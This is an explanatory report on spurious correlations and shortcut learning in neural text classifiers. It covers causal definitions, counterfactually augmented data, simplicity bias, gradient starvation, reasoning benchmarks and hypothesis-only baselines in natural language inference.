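# Spurious correlations and counterfactual adversarial training in neural language models

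## What spurious correlations, shortcuts and counterfactuals are

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, for example as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or a favourable or unfavourable review. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from examples labelled by people, and they pick up whatever patterns help to predict the label. Some of these patterns are relevant to the task, but others, called spurious correlations, come from how people collected the examples. A model that uses spurious correlations scores well until it is given text in which they no longer hold.

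Sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative, provides a simple example. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put actors' names into film reviews and then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. They chose two actors arbitrarily and put one's name only into positive reviews and the other's only into negative ones. This affected 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, or about 75. The model correctly classified 69.9% of negative test reviews that kept their original names. When the name of the actor linked to positive reviews was put into those same reviews, accuracy fell to 33.4%, well below chance, even though the reviewers' opinions were unchanged.

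Classifiers also learn spurious correlations that nobody planted in the data. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple word-counting classifier to real film reviews and found "spielberg" among its strongly positive words and "seagal" among its strongly negative ones. Steven Seagal's surname counted more heavily against a review than the word "failure" did. Neural classifiers learn such correlations too, and these can be harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that they associate "Spielberg" with words of real praise, and the names of targeted groups, such as "gay" and "black", with offensive words.

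In these cases the name is the cue, the feature of the input that is associated with the label. A text's length, punctuation or format can also be a cue. The label-relevant content is the part of the text that determines its label, here the words in which the reviewer praises or criticizes the film. A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and the label in the training data. It does not come from what determines the label, and it may not hold in other data. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on.

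A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset and can be found by counting, whereas finding a shortcut, which is a property of a model, requires testing the model, for example by swapping the name and checking whether the prediction changes. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which also distinguishes the "shortcut opportunities" in the data from the decision rule a network learns. In the paper's toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A fully connected network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. A convolutional network could not have learned that shortcut from the same pictures, because its design makes it insensitive to where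 an object is.

### Confounding and intervention

In real reviews, the link between a name and praise usually has an ordinary explanation. The film under review affects which names appear in the text, and it also affects whether the reviewer had a good evening. A variable that influences two others in this way is a confounder. In a causal graph, where each arrow means "influences", the case has three nodes:

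actor's name ← film → reviewer's verdict

Neither the name nor the verdict directly causes the other. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give a similar account of the word "Titanic". If a search engine tends to return positive reviews of famous films, the title will correlate with positive sentiment in the collected data without causing it.

Causal notation makes the point exact. Let X be the presence of the cue and Y the label. P(Y|X) is the probability of the label among texts in which one *finds* the cue. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of the label when someone *puts* the cue there, whatever the text was about. Suppose that half of all reviews concern film A, which 90% of reviewers like, and half concern film B, which 10% like. Every review of A names the actor and no review of B does. Among the reviews that name the actor, 90% are positive,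 so P(positive|name) = 0.9. Now take reviews at random from the whole collection and write the name into them. The verdicts stay as they were, half of them favourable, and P(positive|do(name)) = 0.5. With U for the film, the two quantities are

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|u) P(u|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|u) P(u)

where the sums run over the films u. Only the weights differ. Finding the name changes the odds of which film the review is about, and inserting it does not. Conventional training aims at P(Y|X), as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation*, observe in proposing a method that trains on altered internal representations instead.

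Selection, like confounding, can create a spurious correlation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will correlate with high scores in the dataset, regardless of how horror films score in general. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) adds another mechanism, in which the label produces the cue. The planted actors are an example, because the experimenters chose each name to match the review's label.

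### Two kinds of counterfactual edit

A counterfactual, in this setting, is a claim about what the correct label for a particular text would have been if one thing in the text had been different. A person can often work this out by making the edit and reading the result. An invented review shows the two edits that matter.

| Version | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Morgan Freeman plays the judge, and the film is dull. | negative |
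| Label-flipping edit | Morgan Freeman plays the judge, and the film is gripping. | positive |
| Label-preserving edit | Adam Sandler plays the judge, and the film is dull. | negative |

A label-flipping edit changes only as much of the label-relevant content as is needed to change the correct label, and leaves everything else, including the cue, as it was. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to write such edits. The edited text had to fit the new label and stay coherent, and workers were to make no unnecessary changes. In one review, the edit changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the wildest and the rating from 3 stars to 8, but still described the film as a sports movie. Counterfactually augmented data is a training set with added copies of its examples,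 edited to flip or preserve the label, each with its correct label.

A label-preserving edit changes the cue but not the correct label. Wang and Culotta approximated such edits by matching sentences from existing reviews. For example, they paired a favourable sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" with an equally favourable one that had "kevin" in the same place. Veitch and colleagues formalize this requirement. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been with the irrelevant attribute set to z. If that attribute is which actor the text names, swapping one actor for another never changes the prediction.

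The two texts in the label-flipping pair differ only in "dull" and "gripping" but have different labels, which shows that the label depends on those words. The label-preserving pair shows what the label does not depend on. Somebody must suspect a cue before they can write a label-preserving edit for it, whereas a label-flipping edit holds every cue fixed, including those nobody has noticed, provided the editor changed nothing else.

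Some cues do not fit neatly into this division. Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to contrast a cue like "Titanic" in a film review with the word "not". The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in a text that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with neither would produce the label. For "Titanic", both are normally about zero. "Not" has a high probability of necessity in many sentences, because deleting it reverses the meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency, because plenty of sentences contain it without having the label. A model should therefore ignore "Titanic", but it should use "not" together with the surrounding words instead of treating it as decisive by itself.

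### Natural language inference and BERT

Negation matters so much in this literature because of one task, natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Entailment here means what an ordinary reader would infer, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, made the task a staple of neural-network research. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and asked them to write three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (entailment),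 "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). About 2,500 workers took part, and the corpus has 570,152 pairs. The workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, so any habit in how they contradicted a caption could become a cue. The best-known such habit is adding a negation word.

Image captions cover a narrow range of English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced the Multi-Genre corpus, known as MultiNLI or MNLI, built by much the same procedure. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and government documents. Both corpora are still in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) revisits them as tests for large language models.

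Most of these experiments use models from the family of BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, which means it converts each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the words on both sides. Google first trained it on a large body of unlabelled text by hiding words and having the model predict them. To make a classifier, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. The model can learn shortcuts during fine-tuning even if the earlier training was sound. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can come to treat a person's name as a sentiment word if the name is unevenly spread over the positive and negative examples, and that small datasets make this worse. BERT is far smaller than current chat models, but its relatives remain common in controlled studies because training them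 repeatedly takes little compute.

### Ordinary training and two kinds of test

Fine-tuning normally follows a principle called empirical risk minimisation. Given n training texts x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, it looks for the model f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. The formula has no term for the reason why a feature predicts the label. If "Freeman" and "gripping" lower the average equally, they are equally good, and Kaushik and colleagues note that standard statistical learning has no concept that would tell them apart.

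The usual test, an in-distribution test, fails to expose shortcuts too. Its examples come from the same source as the training data, typically a random portion that the developers set aside, so a cue that worked in training works again. An out-of-distribution test uses data whose statistics differ. In Geirhos and colleagues' toy example, the network classified new pictures correctly as long as stars and moons stayed in their usual corners, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved.

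Grunenwald and colleagues trained only an output layer on top of the unchanged encoder of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The training data were film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name was planted as a mostly positive cue and Adam Sandler's as a mostly negative one. Ordinary training gave an in-distribution accuracy of 75.5%, but accuracy was 87.0% on test reviews where the name agreed with the label and 57.4% where it pointed the wrong way. A reversed split is a test set made up entirely of misleading examples, in which the cue goes with the opposite label from the one it went with in training.

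However, testing a model on different data is not enough by itself to reveal shortcuts. MNLI has a "matched" test set from the five genres in its training data and a "mismatched" one from five other genres. The best model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI alone scored 72.3% on the first and 72.1% on the second. These scores suggest that the model transfers well between genres, but they provide little evidence about shortcuts, because people wrote the hypotheses to order in all ten genres, and a cue from their writing habits would have helped the model on both sets.

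### The dispute over "spurious"

Researchers agree more on the standard examples of spurious correlations than on the definition. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers to find what researchers objected to in a correlation. The most common objection, in 44% of papers, was that the correlation doesn't generalize to unseen data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes social harm (28%), or differs from how humans reason (18%). Some papers were counted under more than one objection. Only about 4% used a causal definition.

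Kaushik and colleagues are in that small group. They define spurious associations as those due to confounding rather than to a direct or indirect causal path. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, adds coincidence to confounding. A causal definition gives a reason for calling a correlation spurious, but on its own it also covers some harmless correlations. Bell and Wang give the example of the size of the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase drives both, so the link is confounded, but it is steady enough to use for prediction. Confounding in the strict sense also excludes the planted actors and Veitch and colleagues' horror films, where the association arose from the label and from selection.

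Defining spuriousness by instability has the opposite fault. No correlation survives every possible change of data, as Bell and Wang note, so all correlations would be spurious unless the definition were limited to certain changes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. If reviewers in one dataset happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" will predict praise, but other reviewers could easily have the reverse tastes. It is much harder to imagine a community that uses "delicious" as a complaint. Word meanings mostly stay the same across settings, while the frequency with which words occur together changes readily, so associations without a causal basis are also the most likely to fail to hold in new data.

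An association is therefore spurious here if it does not come from what determines the label and may not hold elsewhere. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a similar definition, which requires that a factor be informative about both the text and the label in the training data, and that the dependence between the factor and the label not be guaranteed in general. This report's definition covers confounding, selection and cues that the label produced, but excludes the tides example. One can check the first condition by editing the cue and asking whether the correct label changes, and the second by testing on data in which the association is different.

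Both parts still require judgement. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task, and Veitch and colleagues leave open whether a film's genre is a spurious cue. There may be good reason to use genre when predicting a film's likely rating, but it is spurious when the goal is to determine what a particular reviewer thought.

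## Why training favours the shortcut over the reasoning

Even a perfect learner that knew the training distribution exactly would use a spurious cue under empirical risk minimisation. Real networks also rely on cues that a perfect learner would ignore.

### What an ideal learner does with a cue

Let Y be the label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Let s be the value of the cue and c the label-relevant content. Assume that cue and content are independent given the label. Among positive reviews, for example, those that name the actor praise the film in the same way as those that don't. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a positive label:

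P(Y=1|c,s) / P(Y=0|c,s) = [P(Y=1) P(c,s|Y=1)] / [P(Y=0) P(c,s|Y=0)]

Independence splits P(c,s|Y) into P(c|Y) P(s|Y), so the right-hand side becomes

[P(Y=1) P(c|Y=1)] / [P(Y=0) P(c|Y=0)] × P(s|Y=1) / P(s|Y=0)

By Bayes' rule again, the first factor is the odds from the content alone. Taking logarithms, and writing logit p for log(p/(1−p)), gives

logit P(Y=1|c,s) = logit P(Y=1|c) + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s|Y=1) / P(s|Y=0)]

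In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) prove this result for a model that has learned the training distribution exactly. The cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every text that carries it.

Suppose a name appears in 95% of positive training reviews and 5% of negative ones. Then λ = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. A review whose wording gives it a 20% chance of being positive has odds of 1 to 4. If the review also contains the name, the odds become 19 to 4, and the learner gives it an 83% chance of being positive. This is correct for the training distribution, where 83% of reviews with that wording and that name are positive. On a reversed split, where the name appears in 5% of positives and 95% of negatives, the correct figure for the same review is 1.3%. More training data from the same source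 would not help, because the learner already models that distribution correctly.

Matton and colleagues trained six open-weight language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on cues of this strength. In one task, the model graded solutions to maths problems, and the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. In the other, it distinguished attorneys from paralegals, and 95% of the attorneys but only 5% of the paralegals were men. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the cues were reversed in the test data, models trained to predict only the label averaged 0.077 on maths and 0.378 on occupations. The same models trained on balanced data reached 0.791 and 0.945.

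The formula also implies that a cue should have little effect when the content already makes the label clear. If the wording makes a review 99.9% certain to be positive, a cue of this strength pointing the other way lowers that probability only to 98%. Yet networks often follow the cue even in such cases, which an ideal learner would not do.

### Simplicity bias

Training favours the shortcut partly because gradient descent, which lowers the loss by adjusting a network's weights in small steps, tends to find simple patterns first and may never find the others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below,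 and four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands.

One synthetic dataset had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold on one feature separated the two labels, while the labels alternated across five bands of values in each of the other 49. After training, the researchers shuffled features among the test examples to see which ones the networks used. Shuffling all 49 banded features did not affect accuracy, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. The networks could learn the banded features, as they showed by reaching 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one. Image networks trained on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a vehicle likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

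In the most telling experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and stayed at about 95% test accuracy, whereas an ideal learner would have switched to the complex features.

Shah and colleagues prove that this happens in a small network given one single-cut feature and one three-band feature. Early in training, every example pushes the weight on the single-cut feature in the same direction, so that weight grows quickly. The two outer bands of the three-band feature share a label but lie on opposite sides of zero, so their pushes cancel and the weight on that feature barely changes. The proof uses a loss that drops to zero once the network classifies an example by a large enough margin. Once the single-cut feature provides that margin, the loss no longer drives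 the network to learn the other feature.

How far this applies to ordinary text is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence came from semi-synthetic datasets, where features are easier to define. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. This is plausible for many cues in text, since a model can recognize "Spielberg" from a single word but needs the rest of the sentence to interpret "not".

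### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation, a related mechanism, explains why learning slows after a network has learned the easy feature under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory.

Let m be the model's log-odds for the correct label of a training example. The loss is log(1 + e^−m), and the example's influence on the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). At the start m is about 0 and the influence is 0.5. Suppose the model quickly learns to rely on the actor's name, which raises m to 3 in every review where the name agrees with the label. The influence of those reviews drops to 0.047, less than a tenth of what it was. Any of them that contain the word "gripping" now do little to teach the model what it means. Only the few reviews in which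 the name points to the wrong label still cause large updates.

Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i in the training data weakens what the model learns about j. Formally, this means dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the trained model's response to feature j. *Gradient Starvation* proves that, in a linearized network, the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the two overlap in the examples they help to classify. The paper illustrates this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every position in the book right, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

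To test the mechanism, the researchers added a penalty on large outputs, which stops m from growing and keeps more examples influential. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data. The researchers grouped the photos by hair colour (the label) and gender (the cue), then measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst group. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by three points.

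In a second experiment, on coloured digits, a network with ordinary training scored 23.7% when the link between colour and label was reversed, and a network trained with the penalty scored 68.4%. But colour agreed with the training label about 85% of the time and the digit's shape only 75%, so even an ideal learner would have followed colour when the two disagreed. When the shapes were removed from the images, both networks scored 9.4%, which means the penalized network had learned the colour cue too. It did better on complete images because it had also learned the shapes.

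### Geometric and statistical skews

Simplicity bias depends on the cue being easier to learn than the content. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) removed that advantage by using tasks where a simple linear rule on the content predicts the label perfectly and the cue is right only part of the time. Classifiers still used the cue, for two reasons.

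The first, a geometric skew, concerns the solution that training approaches in the long run. When a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Fitting more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on image data and take it as given.
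2. The cue divides the training set into a majority, where it agrees with the label, and a minority, where it does not.
3. A classifier that uses only the content has to fit both parts, which takes weights of size ‖w_all‖.
4. A classifier that also uses the cue can handle the majority with it. It needs content weights only for the minority, and their size, ‖w_min‖, is much smaller.
5. The second classifier has smaller weights overall, so training moves towards it.

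With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a cue with values +1 and −1, the weight on the cue lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then changes the output by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. As the spurious correlation disappears, r approaches 1 and the upper bound on the weight falls towards zero.

The statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same influence. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction p of them, the first updates change its weight in proportion to p − (1 − p), which is 0.9 for p = 0.95. Later updates could reverse this, since the content alone is sufficient, but by then the loss is small and so are the updates. Where there is no geometric skew, the cue's contribution relative to the content's shrinks no faster than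 the order of ln(p/(1−p))/ln t, where t is training time. For a 95% cue the numerator is 2.94, the same as λ in the earlier example. At that rate, halving the relative contribution requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with the cue agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to fit, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the duplicated set still lost more accuracy when the cue changed. Linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the cue when both skews are absent, but the researchers expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways too.

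### Memorised counterexamples

Most training sets contain some examples that the cue gets wrong, but these may not correct the model, because a large network can memorise them through incidental details that will not recur in new data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied the size of networks trained on CelebA and gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test examples in its worst group. The largest fitted every training photo, including the rare ones of blond men, but its worst-group test error was above 60%, even though its average error was lower than the smallest network's.

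Training favours the shortcut when it leaves fewer examples to memorise. If a cue is right for 95% of 10,000 reviews and the wording is too ambiguous to classify 10% of them, a network that relies on the cue has 500 exceptions to memorise, and one that relies on the wording has 1,000. Memorising takes larger weights, and training favours small ones, so the network learns to rely on the cue. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with many noise features. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the cue, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the content. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the minority of examples where the cue is wrong only if the majority was big enough and the cue was clear enough relative to the content.

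This also explains why the extra weight on rare groups failed. In the linear analysis, a model large enough to separate the training data converges to the same max-margin solution whatever the weights. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size worked because it left fewer ambiguous examples to memorise. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

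Pre-trained language models make better use of rare counterexamples than models without pre-training. In MNLI, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise usually follows from it, but 727 of the 393,000 training pairs are counterexamples, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and doesn't entail it. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested models on HANS, a test set designed to make the word-overlap rule fail. BERT scored 49.9% without pre-training, which is chance, and 62.5% with it. RoBERTa-large, a larger model pre-trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

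Tu and colleagues then removed the high-overlap exceptions from the training data, starting with the clearest. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance on HANS as well. Removing the same number of random examples had little effect. Pre-training therefore helped the models generalize from the exceptions they saw, but did not supply the rule when there were none. Accuracy on the exceptions also kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, whereas average accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three to five. A developer who stops training when average accuracy peaks will therefore stop too early.

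The benefit of pre-training depends on how hard the exceptions to the shortcut are. In a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, 247 pairs use exactly the same words but differ in meaning, as when "smart" and "dumb" swap places. On a test set of such pairs, pre-trained BERT scored 36.1%, while the version without pre-training scored 40.6%. Even with nearly 12,000 training examples of this kind, the models struggled to reach 90%.

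Larger models did worse in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments but better on HANS. The memorisation argument could reconcile these results, although neither study tested it. If pre-training makes the relevant content easier to extract, a model that uses that content has fewer ambiguous examples to memorise, and the cue loses its advantage.

### Logical reasoning as a test case

Formal logic problems have indisputable answers, whereas people can disagree about what a review implies. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on SimpleLogic, a set of artificial deduction problems. Each gives some facts ("Alice is kind"), some rules ("if kind, then brave"; "if brave and tired, then sad") and a query, which is labelled true if it follows from the facts and rules. Here "brave" follows, but "sad" does not, because nothing establishes that Alice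 is tired. Problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings don't affect the answer, and need up to six steps of reasoning.

Forward chaining, a simple procedure, solves every problem. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT can carry out this procedure by setting its weights by hand so that each layer performed one step. The resulting model solved every problem of up to ten steps.

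They then generated training data in two ways. Rule-Priority sampling draws facts and rules at random, then computes the label. Label-Priority sampling first sets which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules consistent with that. Both methods can produce every problem in the space, and the researchers made 560,000 examples with each. The table gives BERT's test accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
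|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learned forward chaining would score well in every row, since the rules of logic are the same in all of them. A model trained on both kinds of data together scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the same mixture. The score fell to 55.2% when the Label-Priority method was changed slightly so that queries had more alternative proofs.

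BERT had learned statistical features such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer tends to be true more often when a problem has more rules. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Unlike an actor's name, this cue comes from the logic itself rather than from how people collected the data. It is still unreliable because the answer depends on which rules are present, and the strength of the association changes with the sampling method.

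Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the cue by balancing true and false answers at each number of rules, up to 80. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on this balanced test set, which confirms that it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on balanced data did better on Label-Priority problems of the same length, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3%, but this is still far below the accuracy that correct reasoning would give.

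Balancing more features quickly increases the number of problems that must be generated. If a fraction q of the problems with a given feature value are true, and q is above one half, getting the same number of problems with an even split of true and false requires generating about 1/(2(1−q)) times as many. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so the factor is about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises the share to 99.1% and the factor to 55.6. These figures cover only one combination of values, and nobody can list all the features that a network might combine.

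### Reasoning models since BERT

SimpleLogic's negative result dates from the BERT era. Zhang and colleagues' model had to answer in one pass through 12 layers, whereas current reasoning models write out intermediate steps. Many also learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards correct final answers. Researchers still use the SimpleLogic format to study deduction without written steps, as in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026).

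Reasoning models can follow much longer chains than those in SimpleLogic. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on yes-or-no deduction problems. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate up to 16 steps and declined at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to 12 steps but near chance at 22, and several other models approached chance soon after 10. Accuracy can decline like this without a shortcut, because a model that follows the right procedure and performs each step correctly 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

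Performance also depends on the direction of the reasoning. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, were much better at deducing consequences than at inferring causes from observations (abduction). The paper suggests that developers train models less for abduction.

Reinforcement learning can produce strategies that transfer if the model is already competent. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained models on one kind of causal question and tested them on others. Models with at least 7 billion parameters transferred better after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on correct answers, but models with 3 billion parameters failed to reason before and after training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses synthetic tasks that models can solve with several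 identifiable strategies, so researchers can see which strategy the rewards reinforce and whether it still works when the data changes.

Tests of reasoning can contain superficial cues to the answers, even when a program generates fresh questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLADDER, a widely used generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Many of its questions describe a causal graph and several probabilities, but a model can answer them by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple classifier built from decision trees, scored 87% using surface features of the text, about the same as current language models. After training on 16,000 examples, four language models that had scored between 52% and 64% all scored above 94%.

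Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background conditions and the causal graph, which the questions need to have a unique answer. Five frontier models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies in their training data. The deletions alone don't prove this, because a competent reasoner might make a sensible default assumption and often give the same answer. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data, and an earlier analysis rated CLADDER among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts. Stronger evidence comes from CounterBench, a newer test with similar design and phrasing. Models that did well on CLADDER scored no better than chance on it.

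## Finding the shortcuts in a dataset and checking that the model uses them

CLADDER's questions contained cues that let even a random forest do well. Researchers often begin a search for shortcuts by deliberately training a classifier that cannot do the task properly and measuring how well it does. If it does well, they look for the responsible cues by counting, then edit those cues out of individual examples to test whether a trained model's predictions depend on them.

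### Training on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of the input, which should not be enough to determine the label. The usual version in natural language inference is the hypothesis-only baseline, which is trained on hypotheses without their premises. A reader can't tell whether the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a premise without reading the premise. If a hypothesis-only classifier is more accurate than the majority baseline, which always predicts the most common label, the hypotheses contain information about the labels.

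*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It correctly classified 67.0% of SNLI test examples from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the majority baseline. The cues therefore carried over almost fully to genres not in the training data.

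In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same check on ten datasets with a recurrent neural network, which beat the majority baseline on six. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the ten datasets. The MNLI figures are for the matched development set, and the rest are for test data.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Majority | Hypothesis only |
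|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Templates about participants in an event | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions joined to their answers | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

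The gain was largest where people wrote the hypothesis to fit a label. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a high score does not show which cue the classifier used. The classifier may also have learned something that is not spurious. On SPR, Poliak and colleagues' model correctly guessed that "Mr. Falls was sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false. It had learned something about people and campaigns, which is legitimate knowledge even if the task was meant to test something else.

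In FN+, the model had probably learned to detect bad grammar, a cue that is harder to defend. The dataset's builders made false hypotheses by replacing a word with a bad paraphrase, which produced sentences like "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses the model correctly classified as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly classified as not entailed.

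A dataset with a low score can still contain cues that appear only when a model sees both sentences. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives the example of the hypothesis "A boy is crying", which occurs with both entailment and contradiction and so does not determine the label alone. But the premises of the contradictions mention a camera, usually because a child is smiling at it. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "camera" and "crying" occur together, without working out what the child is doing.

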